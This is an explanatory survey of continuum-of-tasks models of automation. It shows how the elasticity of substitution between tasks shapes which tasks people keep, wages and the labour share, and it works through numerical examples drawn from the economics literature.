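# Continuum-of-tasks models of automation: how the elasticity of substitution shapes the long-run division of work

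## Terms and assumptions the models share

Continuum-of-tasks models treat production as a long range of separate pieces of work, each of which people or machines can do. Economists use them to study automation, the switch of a task from labour to capital (machines, software and other equipment). They use most of these models to work out which tasks people would still do if machines improved without end, and what share of income people would earn for doing them. The answer depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

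*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) traces the approach to Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, in which growth comes from innovations that move product lines from workers to machines. Economists had usually put total capital and total labour into a single formula and described new technology as making one or the other more productive. In that formula an industrial robot can only count as better capital, and better capital always raises everyone's wages. A task model also includes the robot's takeover of work somebody used to do, which can lower that person's wage.

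### Tasks and the formula that combines them

Give every task a number i between 0 and 1. A set of tasks then has a length: the tasks from 0 to 0.4 make up 40% of all tasks. The automated share, β, is the length of the set that machines do, and people do the remaining 1 − β. The output of task i is

y(i) = ψK(i)K(i) + ψL(i)L(i)

where K(i) and L(i) are the capital and labour at work on the task. The task productivities ψK(i) and ψL(i) give how much of it one unit of capital or one unit of labour produces. If a robot welds 40 car bodies a day and a welder 10, one robot and two welders together weld 60. Where machines cannot do a task at all, ψK(i) is zero. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, build their model on such a threshold, with tasks on one side open to machines and people alike and tasks on the other side open only to people. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal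 Pressure* (2026) has the same arrangement.

Total output Y combines all the tasks:

Y = (∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

This is the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) aggregator. It raises each task's output to a power, adds up the results over all tasks, and raises the sum to the inverse of that power. How tasks combine depends only on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. Some papers write ρ for the exponent (σ − 1)/σ, so a negative ρ means σ is below 1; others write λ for σ itself. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but its limit there is a geometric average, which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

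The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which firms increase their use of one task relative to another when its relative price falls by one percent. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1, and a task that gets cheaper then takes a smaller share of total spending. For example, if a task gets 10% cheaper and firms use only about 5% more of it, they spend less on it. Tasks are substitutes when σ is above 1, and a task that gets cheaper then takes a larger share.

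Economists apply this formula at different scales. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, use it for a whole economy, while Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, mostly have in mind a sector such as agriculture or motor vehicles. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) contains a version for a single job. The size of a "task" also varies. Korinek and Suh's "atomistic" tasks are far smaller than the entries in O*NET, the US database of occupations. Teaching economics, for example, breaks up into recalling theories, preparing slides, understanding a student's question and many other tasks. Jones and Tonetti think of broader tasks, such as tilling the soil, which farmers did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. On either view, the list of tasks can stay the same for centuries while the methods change. Other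 economists, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, let the list grow.

### Substitution within a task and between tasks

The plus sign in the task equation reflects a strong assumption that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. Any amount of welding by people can be replaced by the same amount of welding by robots, with no loss. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, defends this as a fair description of narrow tasks, since a welding robot replaces a human welder at welding car parts. Programming and maintaining the robot count as other tasks, which may stay with people. The assumption fits less well where some customers prefer to deal with a person, or where a machine needs an operator at its side, and Restrepo notes that economists can relax it for such cases.

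The elasticity σ measures how well one task can substitute for another. A car maker needs both welding and inspection, and when σ is below 1, even a lot of extra welding makes up poorly for missing inspection. Once a robot can weld more cheaply than a person, it does all of the welding, whatever the value of σ.

The most common misreading of the models is to confuse these two kinds of substitution. An economy with σ = 0.3 can automate nearly every task, so a low σ does not mean that machines are poor replacements for people. The low σ then makes the few tasks left to people more valuable. Jones and Tonetti deliberately include both complementarity and substitution in one model, because a single formula in total capital and total labour can represent only one of them.

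A third elasticity, between capital and labour in the economy as a whole, is the one economists most often try to measure. When wages rise, firms cut back on the tasks that people do, to an extent that depends on σ, and also hand some borderline tasks to machines. Because the second response adds to the first, the economy-wide elasticity is at least as large as σ, and larger wherever people and machines compete for borderline tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a case, due to Hubmer and Restrepo, in which tasks are complements but the economy-wide elasticity is exactly 1. A measured capital–labour elasticity therefore gives only an upper bound on σ.

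### When one task's output becomes infinite

Two tasks are enough to show the effect of the elasticity of substitution, σ. The tasks have equal weight, so total output is Y = (½y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), and the output of each task starts at 1. A machine does task 1 and keeps improving, while a person keeps producing one unit of task 2.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
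| Total output when task 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total output when task 1 = 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Total output when task 1 is infinite | 2 | infinite | infinite |
| Total output when task 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Share of income earned by task 2 when task 1 = 100 | 99% | 50% | 9% |

At σ = 0.5, an infinite amount of task 1 only doubles total output, and almost all of that gain is reached by the time the machine produces 100 units. At σ = 1, total output grows without limit, but only with the square root of the machine's output. At σ = 2, total output also grows without limit, but much faster, and the economy could still produce without one of the tasks.

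A weak link is a scarce task that limits total output because tasks are complements. In the left-hand column, that is task 2. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who traces the idea to the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded in 1986 because its O-rings, rubber seals between two parts, turned brittle in the cold, and Jones says the accident helped inspire Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model of production. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a more everyday example. A desktop computer has about 100 million times more transistors than people had to work with in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which matrix the computer should invert.

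Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for the ceiling. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of spending, and its output becomes infinite while nothing else changes. With σ below 1, total output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

For s = ½ and σ = 0.5, this gives the doubling in the table. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would add only about 2% to output at that σ. Any σ below 1 guarantees a ceiling on output, but the ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. With half of spending automated, the factor is 1.35 at σ = 0.3, 8 at σ = 0.75 and 512 at σ = 0.9. The formula also leaves out workers freed by automation. If a worker moves from task 1 to task 2 and doubles its output, total output in the σ = 0.5 example reaches 4.

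The bottom row of the table shows who gets the income. The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of machines. As long as the machine does only task 1 and the person does only task 2, better machines raise the labour share to 99% when σ is 0.5 and lower it to 9% when σ is 2. The rise at low σ is an instance of the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that slowly improving sectors take up a growing part of spending. Automation has the opposite effect, because income moves to capital when the machine also takes over some of the person's tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, describes the outcome as a race between these two forces.

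### Why a continuum, and what it hides

With ten tasks, automation would happen in ten steps, and wages and income shares would jump at each one. With a continuum, the automated share of tasks, β, can rise smoothly from 0.40 to 0.41, so calculus applies. The cutoff task is the one that costs the same whether people or machines do it, and automation is the movement of that cutoff along the range. Jones and Tonetti infer that, because the two costs are equal at the moment of switching, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving at a task where the person had improved slowly.

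On a continuum, a single task has no length and therefore no weight. Suppose tasks of total length m each produce an amount y, and all other tasks produce an infinite amount. For σ below 1, total output is then (1/m)^(σ/(1−σ)) times y. At σ = 0.5 that is 2y when half the tasks lag behind, 20y when a twentieth do, and 1,000y when a thousandth do. For a single task, m is zero and output has no ceiling. The economy could lose that task and produce as much as before, whereas the failure of one part destroyed the Challenger shuttle. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge in a footnote that their bound, by which output cannot exceed that of the scarcest task, strictly needs a countable list of separate tasks. On the continuum, a weak link has to be a set of tasks with positive length. People may therefore keep some work forever without holding output back if the length of what they keep shrinks towards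 zero, so it matters how fast it shrinks.

### Growth over time

Capital accumulation is the growth of the stock of machines, equal to investment minus wear and tear. If an economy has capital of 250, invests 20 a year and loses 5% of its capital, or 12.5, to wear, its capital grows by 7.5, or 3%. If capital and output both keep growing at 3% a year and income shares don't change, the economy is on a balanced growth path. Economists care about such paths because history roughly resembles one. Jones puts US growth at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years, and Aghion and colleagues add that the capital share was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, through repeated waves of automation. A model in which automation steadily raises the capital share has to account for that stability.

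Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour does not explain. Economists calculate it by weighting the growth of each input by its share of income and subtracting the total from output growth. For example, if output grows by 3%, capital by 3% with a share of 0.35, and labour by 1% with a share of 0.65, the two inputs account for 1.7 percentage points of output growth and TFP growth is the remaining 1.3 points.

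The models differ in how they supply capital, which matters a good deal for wages. Aghion and colleagues assume that a constant fraction of output is invested, so capital builds up over time. Farboodi and colleagues hold it fixed in their basic version. Acemoglu and colleagues have firms make machines to order at a constant cost. Under that assumption, any automation that saves money must raise the average wage, because competition passes the savings on and they can't go to the machines, whose cost is constant. This result fails when the capital stock is fixed. Korinek and Suh find that wages then rise with automation at first and later fall, as displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks and the machines are spread over more tasks.

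### Markets and workers

Nearly all the models assume competitive markets. Firms take wages and prices as given, each task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost, and each worker or machine earns what the last unit of its kind adds to output. Jones and Tonetti rely on this when they infer productivity from data on pay. Restrepo notes that the assumption excludes employers with the power to hold wages down and workers who earn more than their skills would earn elsewhere.

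The models also assume full employment. In the simplest versions, the number of workers is constant and wages adjust until all of them have work, so automation can lower pay but cannot cause unemployment. Restrepo instead lets the supply of labour respond to the wage. Farboodi and colleagues leave out unemployment to focus on how data improves machines.

Finally, workers can move freely between tasks. Many of the growth models have only one kind of labour, and a person whose task is automated immediately takes up another at the going wage. This is probably the least realistic of the three assumptions over a span of years or decades. Acemoglu and colleagues, who divide workers into groups with different skills, studied 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. They estimate that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours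 of work per person fell by 8.2%. With one kind of labour and free movement, relative wages would not fall, and with a fixed supply of labour, neither would hours. A rising labour share in one of the simpler models therefore describes workers as a whole, and is compatible with heavy losses for the people whose tasks were automated.

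## Who does which task at a given moment

At any given moment in the model, the amounts of capital and labour, K and L, are fixed, as is the productivity of people and machines in every task. Competition between firms then determines which tasks machines do, how much capital or labour each task gets, and what wages and the return on capital are. Growth is a succession of these outcomes as the capital stock and the productivities change.

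### The cutoff rule

Let w be the wage and r the rental rate, the price of using one unit of capital for as long as one unit of labour. One unit of task i costs r/ψK(i) if a machine produces it and w/ψL(i) if a person does. Firms pick whichever is cheaper, so they use capital wherever

ψK(i)/ψL(i) ≥ r/w

and labour everywhere else. Take the robot that welds 40 car bodies a day against a welder's 10. Firms use it as long as a day's rent is at most four times a day's wage. Now suppose the robot could also inspect 12 bodies a day, against a person's 10. If the rent is twice the wage, the robot welds and the person inspects, although the robot is better at both. Only the ratio of the two productivities matters, which economists call comparative advantage.

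Economists usually number the tasks so that this ratio falls from left to right. Machines then do the tasks from 0 to the cutoff task, β, and people do the tasks from β to 1.

The rule does not contain σ, because it compares costs within a single task. But the market sets r and w at levels where firms want to use exactly the capital and labour that exist, and how much of each they want to use depends on σ. Two economies with the same workers and machines but different values of σ therefore end up with a different r/w and a different cutoff.

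The division of work does not depend on σ if people and machines are equally productive in every task that machines can do, as Korinek and Suh assume in a model that reserves the other tasks for people. Suppose there are three units of capital per worker. As long as machines can do less than three quarters of tasks, each machine task gets more capital than each human task gets labour. Labour is then the scarcer input, so the wage exceeds the rental rate and firms give machines every task they can do. Above three quarters, the wage equals the rental rate and people do some of the tasks that machines can do. This threshold depends only on the amounts of capital and labour, but below it σ still affects the wage relative to the rental rate. If machines can do half of tasks, the wage is 3^(1/σ) times the rental rate, which is 9 times at σ = 0.5 and 1.7 times at σ = 2.

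The cutoff rule also treats each task separately, which may be wrong for some kinds of AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps and let AI carry out neighbouring steps as one uninterrupted chain. They show that assigning each step by comparative advantage can then be a mistake. For instance, if AI already does steps 3 and 5, a firm might also give it step 4 to avoid passing the work back and forth, even though a person would be cheaper for that step on its own. The standard continuum model leaves out this effect because it has no handovers.

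### How much labour and capital each task gets

Once the cutoff is known, the next thing to work out is how people spread over the tasks they keep. Set the price of final output at 1 and write p(i) for the cost of one unit of task i. By the definition of σ, firms then use

y(i) = Y p(i)^(−σ)

so a task that costs 1% less than another gets about σ% more output. In a task that people do, the cost is w/ψL(i) and the output is ψL(i)L(i). Putting both into the formula and solving for labour gives

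L(i) = Y w^(−σ) ψL(i)^(σ−1)

Output Y and the wage w are the same for every task, so labour per task varies only with ψL(i)^(σ−1). When people are more productive at a task, each unit takes fewer hours, but the task is also cheaper, so firms want more units of it. If σ is below 1, the saving in hours outweighs the extra demand, and more labour goes to the tasks at which people are less productive. The reverse holds if σ is above 1.

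Suppose a person can produce four units an hour of one task and one unit an hour of another:

| Productive task relative to the other | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 2 | 4 | 16 |

At σ = 0.5, a task that people do four times as fast as another gets half as many hours. Since every worker earns the same wage, the total wages paid for it are also half as large.

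Capital follows the same formula, with r in place of w and ψK in place of ψL, so capital per task varies with ψK(i)^(σ−1). In Farboodi and colleagues' model, machines are more productive at tasks for which firms have more data. Firms therefore allocate more capital to data-poor tasks when tasks are complements, but can allocate more to data-rich tasks when tasks are substitutes.

At the cutoff task the two costs are equal, so firms want the same output whether people or machines produce it. This condition links the tasks done by people to those done by machines, and the worked example below relies on it.

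### A formula in total capital and total labour

Adding up the tasks on each side of the cutoff reduces the whole continuum to a formula with two inputs:

Y = ((BK)^((σ−1)/σ) + (AL)^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

B = (∫ ψK(i)^(σ−1) di)^(1/(σ−1)), over the tasks machines do

A = (∫ ψL(i)^(σ−1) di)^(1/(σ−1)), over the tasks people do

BK is effective capital and AL is effective labour. The two terms inside the outer brackets also determine who earns what. The capital share is (BK/Y)^((σ−1)/σ), the labour share is (AL/Y)^((σ−1)/σ), and so

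capital income / labour income = (BK/AL)^((σ−1)/σ)

Doubling effective capital halves capital's income relative to labour's at σ = 0.5, where the exponent is −1, and raises it by 41% at σ = 2, where the exponent is ½. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that its exponents are the lengths of the two sets of tasks. If people do 40% of tasks, they earn 40% of income, regardless of how well they do them.

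This formula looks like the one in total capital and total labour that economists used before task models, but A and B now have definite meanings. Jones and Tonetti use it to settle the old question of whether a better computer counts as more effective capital or, because it saves its user's time, as more effective labour. In a task model, a better computer raises ψK in the tasks that computers do, and therefore raises B. It does not change A, but it can still raise wages because the user's own tasks become scarcer relative to the computer's.

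The cutoff is also inside both A and B. If people are equally productive in all their tasks, and machines in all of theirs, the two expressions simplify to

B = ψK (1/β)^(1/(1−σ)) and A = ψL (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, moving the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts B from 6.25ψK to 4ψK and raises A from 2.8ψL to 4ψL, because the same capital is spread over more tasks and the same labour over fewer. Jones and Tonetti call this effect capital depleting, and it means automation can look in the data like a fall in the productivity of capital, even though the machines are no worse than before. With σ above 1, automation instead raises effective capital and lowers effective labour. At σ = 2, for example, B is βψK and A is (1 − β)ψL.

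The formulas for the income shares hold even though the cutoff can move. A firm that shifts a task across the cutoff neither gains nor loses by it, so the shift doesn't affect what one more machine or worker adds to output. But holding A and B constant is a mistake when K changes a lot, as the following example shows.

### An example with numbers

If people have a productivity of 1 in every task and machines have a productivity of 1 − i in task i, then machines are as good as people at task 0, half as good at task 0.5 and useless at task 1. The fraction of tasks that people keep is x = 1 − β, and capital per worker is κ = K/L.

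At the cutoff task, machine productivity is 1 − β and a person's is 1, so the cutoff rule gives r/w = x. Therefore x is both the fraction of tasks people keep and the price of capital relative to labour.

People are equally productive everywhere, so they spread evenly over their tasks. Each task gets L/x units of labour and has an output of L/x. Capital per task varies with (1 − i)^(σ−1), and making it add up to K gives

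K(i) = σK(1 − i)^(σ−1)/(1 − x^σ)

At the cutoff, machine output is x times this amount of capital, or σKx^σ/(1 − x^σ). Setting it equal to L/x and rearranging gives one equation in x:

κσx^(σ+1) = 1 − x^σ

For σ = 1 this equation is the quadratic κx² = 1 − x, and for other values it can be solved by computer or by trial and error. The ratio of capital's income to labour's, rK/wL, equals κx. In the table, output per worker and the wage are both 1 in an economy without machines, for every σ.

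| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One unit of capital per worker (κ = 1)** | | | |
| Automated share, β | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Labour share | 63% | 62% | 60% |
| Output per worker | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.81 |
| Wage | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| **100 units of capital per worker (κ = 100)** | | | |
| Automated share, β | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Labour share | 14% | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Output per worker | 37.9 | 44.7 | 54.5 |
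| Wage | 5.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

A hundredfold rise in machine productivity in every task would have the same effect on β, the labour share, output and the wage as the hundredfold rise in capital.

People do fewer tasks but earn a larger share of income when tasks are complements (σ < 1) than when they are substitutes (σ > 1). At κ = 100, people do 6% of tasks and earn 14% of income if σ = 0.5, compared with 17% of tasks and less than 6% of income if σ = 2.

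Machines are best at the tasks near 0. When σ is 0.5, the economy has limited use for more of those tasks, so only 39% of the capital goes to the first half of the range. The rest goes to tasks at which machines are mediocre. Capital is then plentiful at the cutoff and its price falls relative to the wage, so firms find it worth automating tasks where a machine is only 6% as productive as a person. People end up doing a small set of tasks that are scarce and therefore expensive.

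When σ is 2, it is profitable to concentrate capital in the tasks machines do best, and 77% of it goes to the first half. Capital stays expensive relative to labour, so people do many of the later tasks. But buyers can easily do with less of those tasks, and they spend little on them. In this example, a higher σ leaves people with more tasks and a smaller share of income at every κ.

The labour share at σ = 0.5 falls from 63% to 14%, which is perhaps more surprising. In the two-input formula, more capital raises the labour share whenever σ is below 1. If the cutoff stayed at 0.41, the same would happen here. A hundred times more capital would raise the labour share to 99%, but output per worker would reach only 2.8, because the human tasks would limit total output. When the cutoff can move, capital also takes over some of those tasks. Output per worker rises to 37.9, and although workers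 get only 14% of it, their wage is 5.3, compared with 2.8 when the cutoff is fixed.

The gradual decline of machine productivity is partly responsible for such a large shift. Jones and Tonetti use the more general form (1 − i)^μ for the productivity of machines relative to people, where a higher μ means that machines lose their advantage faster. With μ = 3, a machine at task 0.5 is only an eighth as productive as a person. At κ = 100, the results compare as follows:

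| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share, μ = 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Automated share, μ = 3 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Labour share, μ = 1 | 14% | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Labour share, μ = 3 | 48% | 29% | 12% |

Starting from μ = 1 and σ = 2, raising μ to 3 lifts the labour share from 5.6% to 12%, while lowering σ to 0.5 instead lifts it to 14%. At σ = 0.5, the same rise in μ lifts the share from 14% to 48%. Predicting how income divides therefore requires knowing both σ and how steeply machine productivity falls around the cutoff. That steepness is hard to measure because nobody uses machines for tasks at which they are still too expensive.

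### More than one cutoff

The tasks that suit machines best can lie in the middle of the range, with those that suit people best at both ends. Suppose people again have a productivity of 1 everywhere, but machines have a productivity of 4i(1 − i), which is zero at both ends and 1 in the middle. If r/w is 0.75, firms automate the tasks from 0.25 to 0.75 and people keep a quarter of the range on each side. If r/w falls to 0.36, machines do everything from 0.1 to 0.9. The automated share β is the distance between the two cutoff tasks, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Jones and Tonetti allow any finite number of cutoffs, with machine work and human work alternating along the range.

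With only one kind of labour, a task's position in the numbering doesn't affect output or income. The CES aggregator and the formulas for A, B and the income shares don't depend on task order, so one can renumber the tasks by ψK/ψL, from highest to lowest, and the two cutoffs become one. Position matters when the numbering represents something, such as complexity, and some workers are better than others at complex tasks.

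### When workers differ in skill

Acemoglu and Autor, in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, built an early task model of this kind, in which workers have low, middle or high skill and machines can take over tasks from any of them. The cutoff rule is almost the same. Each skill group g has its own wage wg and productivity ψg(i), and task i goes to the skill group or machines that can do it at the lowest cost, which is r/ψK(i) for machines and wg/ψg(i) for group g. Cutoffs now separate groups of workers from each other as well as workers from machines.

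In the version that Acemoglu and colleagues solve, the wage of group g is

wg = (Y Γg/Lg)^(1/σ), with Γg = ∫ ψg(i)^(σ−1) di over the group's tasks

where Lg is the number of workers in the group. They call Γg the group's task share. If the group's productivity is 1 in all its tasks, Γg is just their length. Suppose the group then loses a tenth of its tasks to machines, while total output stays the same and the group cannot move into other tasks. Its wage falls by 19% at σ = 0.5 and by 5% at σ = 2. With a low σ, crowding the same people into fewer tasks pushes down the price of those tasks a lot.

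In practice, a group that loses tasks can usually move to others. Its lower wage makes it the cheapest choice for some borderline tasks that other groups were doing, which passes part of the wage loss on to those groups. They then compete harder for the next group's tasks, and so on. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects. These effects reduce the first group's wage loss, and they never lower another group's wage by more than the first group's.

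How far a ripple travels depends on σ and on how much the groups differ. In an example from Acemoglu and Zilibotti, low-skilled workers have a productivity of 1 − i, high-skilled workers have a productivity of i, and σ is 1. The elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 2 rather than 1 because firms can respond to a change in relative wages by shifting tasks from one group to the other. The elasticity would be even higher if the two productivities changed more gradually across tasks.

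*Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) goes furthest in working out where the borders lie. Its model has a continuum of skills as well as tasks, and more skilled workers have a comparative advantage in more complex tasks. Machines can end up doing the simplest tasks, the most complex ones, or a range in the middle. The middle case, which the paper calls interior automation, is the most interesting because economists have found that automation in rich countries mainly hit middle-wage jobs.

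A common explanation, which they credit to David Autor, is that cleaning a room or caring for a patient takes dexterity and tacit knowledge that machines lack. Acemoglu and Loebbing add a second reason, which is that people who do such work are cheap. Machines stay out of the simplest task if

w0/ψ0(0) < r/ψK(0)

where w0 is the wage of the least skilled worker and ψ0(0) is that worker's productivity in the simplest task. Suppose a cleaner earns $12 an hour and cleans four rooms, while a machine costs $35 an hour and cleans ten. The cleaner costs $3 a room and the machine $3.50, so the cleaner keeps the job, although the machine is more than twice as fast. Autor's explanation makes the right-hand side of the inequality large, and Acemoglu and Loebbing's makes the left-hand side small.

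The two explanations differ in what would happen if low wages rose. A minimum wage of $16 would raise the cleaner's cost to $4 a room, and the machine would take over unless somewhat more skilled workers could do the job for less than $3.50. A shortage of low-skilled workers would also favour the machine. Acemoglu and Loebbing cite a study which found that US farms replaced labour with capital after the end of the Bracero Program shut out about half a million Mexican farmworkers. They also cite research that links higher low-skill wages to more automation patents. Both findings support the idea that wages at the bottom affect what firms automate, but they don't establish how much of the loss of middle-paid work comes from cheap labour at the bottom and how much from technical difficulty.

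When the cost of machines falls a little, both cutoffs move outwards. Workers whose tasks lie closest to the automated range lose most relative to others, while the least and most skilled are partly sheltered. If costs keep falling, and even the least skilled workers have a comparative advantage over machines in complex tasks rather than simple ones, the lower cutoff eventually reaches zero. Machines then do all the simple tasks, and the heaviest losses move from the middle of the wage distribution to the bottom. Acemoglu and Loebbing fit their model to US wages in 1980 and to estimates of automation's effect on them up to 2016. In the fitted model, a second, equal fall in machine costs raises inequality by more than the first, because it reaches further into low-paid work.

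## Where the division of work ends as machines keep improving

If machines improve without limit, the cutoff between machine and human tasks keeps moving, and people do fewer and fewer tasks. Even without automation, people get better at their own tasks at different speeds, which can move most workers into a small part of the work.

### Human tasks that improve at different speeds

Suppose people keep a fixed set of tasks, and their productivity stays constant in half of them and grows by 3% a year in the other half. Labour per task is proportional to ψL(i)^(σ−1), so once people are ψ times as productive in the improving half as in the constant half, a fraction 1/(1 + ψ^(σ−1)) of all workers are in the constant half.

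| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast half 4 times as productive** | | | |
| Share of workers in the slow half | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| Growth of total output per year | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| **Fast half 100 times as productive** | | | |
| Share of workers in the slow half | 91% | 50% | 1% |
| Growth of total output per year | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Output growth is the average of the tasks' growth rates, weighted by each task's share of workers. With σ below 1, workers gather in the slow tasks, and growth falls towards the rate of the slowest task, which is zero here. At σ = 0.5, output can never exceed four times its starting level. With σ above 1, workers gather in the fast tasks, and growth rises towards the rate of the fastest task.

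The left-hand column shows the Baumol effect among tasks. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, gave the example of a horn quintet. A half-hour performance by five players takes two and a half hours of labour, and there is no good way to speed it up. Factory workers get faster, and because musicians' wages have to keep up with theirs, concerts keep getting more expensive relative to factory goods such as air conditioners.

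Baumol's best-known results are that labour drifts into the stagnant sector and that growth tends to zero. Both assume that the two sectors' outputs stay in a fixed ratio, the extreme case of σ = 0. Suppose the sectors start with equal workforces and productivity in the progressive one grows by 2% a year. The economy's growth rate then falls from 1% to 0.24% over a century, by which time 88% of workers are in the stagnant sector. Baumol also considered σ = 1, where relative spending on the two sectors stays constant and the stagnant sector's output shrinks relative to the other's. He thought stately houses had almost disappeared because their running costs rose, whereas families kept paying ever higher college fees.

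Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, extended the argument to many sectors and to any elasticity. Their sectors produce consumer goods rather than tasks, but the rule for moving labour is the same. If productivity grows at rates g(i) and g(j) in two sectors, then

growth of L(i) − growth of L(j) = (1 − σ)(g(j) − g(i))

If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5 and productivity grows 0% a year in one sector and 3% in another, employment grows 1.5 percentage points a year faster in the slower sector. Nearly all of this labour eventually moves to the sector with the slowest productivity growth whenever σ is below 1, and to the one with the fastest whenever σ is above 1.

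Sectors with intermediate productivity growth can gain workers first and lose them later. For example, if productivity in three sectors of equal size grows by 0%, 1% and 3% a year, again with σ = 0.5, the middle sector gains workers at first because its productivity grows more slowly than the average of 1.33%. But the average falls as labour moves towards the slowest sector. After 46 years it drops below 1%, and the middle sector starts to lose workers. Ngai and Pissarides point out that manufacturing employment followed a shallow curve of this kind in all 16 rich countries that the economic historian Angus Maddison studied.

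They also note that σ depends on how finely one divides the economy. Word processors are a good substitute for typewriters, so labour moved to the product that was improving faster. Broad categories such as manufactured goods and services are much harder to substitute for each other, so labour moves to the category that is improving more slowly.

Growth continues in their model, unlike in Baumol's, because every sector uses capital as well as labour and a constant share of workers goes on making capital goods. If productivity in making those goods rises by 2% a year and capital earns a third of income, capital per worker grows by 3% a year. In the long run, this raises output per person by 1% a year even in a sector whose own productivity never improves. In a continuum model, a task that people do uses no capital, so more capital doesn't raise their output in that task. The slowest human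 tasks therefore limit growth unless machines take them over.

### Three possible endings

Now let the cutoff move. Write the productivity of machines relative to people in task i as q × f(i). The function f describes which tasks suit machines and stays the same, while q, the general quality of machines, rises without limit. People are equally productive in every task. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three cases, which differ in the value of f at the far end of the range:

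- f is zero for a whole stretch of tasks, so people keep those tasks forever.
- f is positive for every task, so machines eventually do everything.
- f falls to zero only at the very last task, so the human set keeps shrinking but never disappears.

One formula gives the income shares in all three. Since the two costs are equal at the cutoff task, a task i that machines do costs f(β)/f(i) times as much as a human task. If machines are ten times as productive at welding as at the cutoff task, for example, welding costs a tenth as much as a human task. Spending on a task varies with its cost to the power 1 − σ. Add this up over the tasks machines do, divide by the length of the human set, x = 1 − β, and the result is

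capital income / labour income = (1/x) ∫ (f(β)/f(i))^(1−σ) di, for i from 0 to β

Machine quality, q, does not appear in the formula, so better machines change the income shares only by moving the cutoff. The table gives the long-run labour share. In the middle row, f takes the earlier form (1 − i)^μ near the last task.

| | σ below 1 | σ = 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep some tasks forever | 100% | Length of the set they keep | 0% |
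| Human set shrinks towards zero | 1 − 1/(μ(1 − σ)) if μ(1 − σ) exceeds 1, otherwise 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Machines do every task | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose people keep 5% of tasks forever. As machines improve, the cutoff between machine and human tasks approaches the edge of that 5%, where machines are barely productive. Nearly all machine tasks then cost almost nothing relative to a human task. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, the share of spending on machine tasks shrinks toward zero and people end up earning all the income. If σ = 1, people earn 5% of income, matching their share of tasks. If σ is above 1, buyers spend almost everything on the cheap machine tasks and the labour share goes to zero. Wages still rise in that case because human work becomes scarcer relative to machine work, but machine owners' income rises faster.

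With σ below 1, it can take a very large amount of capital per worker to bring the labour share near 100%. In one version of the model by Aghion and colleagues, machines and people are equally productive at any automated task. If 95% of tasks are automated and σ = 0.5, the ratio of capital income to labour income is 361L/K, where K is capital and L is the number of workers. The labour share is 5% with 19 units of capital per worker, 50% with 361 units, and 99% only with about 36,000.

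Output has a ceiling in this case when σ is below 1. By the earlier formula, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 20 times what people could produce without machines, if the number of people in each remaining task doesn't change. If the whole workforce moves into the remaining 5% of tasks, each task gets 20 times as much labour, and the ceiling rises to 400 times what people could produce without machines. From then on, output grows only as fast as people get better at the tasks they keep. At σ = 1, the same 5% of tasks would slow growth much less. With a constant share of output going into new machines, output per person would eventually grow 19 times as fast as machine productivity, even if people never improved.

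If machines have some productivity even at the last task, they eventually do every task, because the wage rises enough to make them the cheaper choice everywhere. In Jones and Tonetti's growth model this happens in finite time. Output is then proportional to capital, and each unit of capital keeps getting more productive, so the growth rate rises without limit.

People may still find work after machines can do the last task if wages adjust, but no firm will pay them more than it would pay for machines to do the same work. If the existing machines could do 1,000 times as much of the last task as the whole workforce could, workers would together earn at most a thousandth of what machine owners earn. This bound doesn't depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, and it tends to zero as machines improve.

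### When the last tasks keep getting harder

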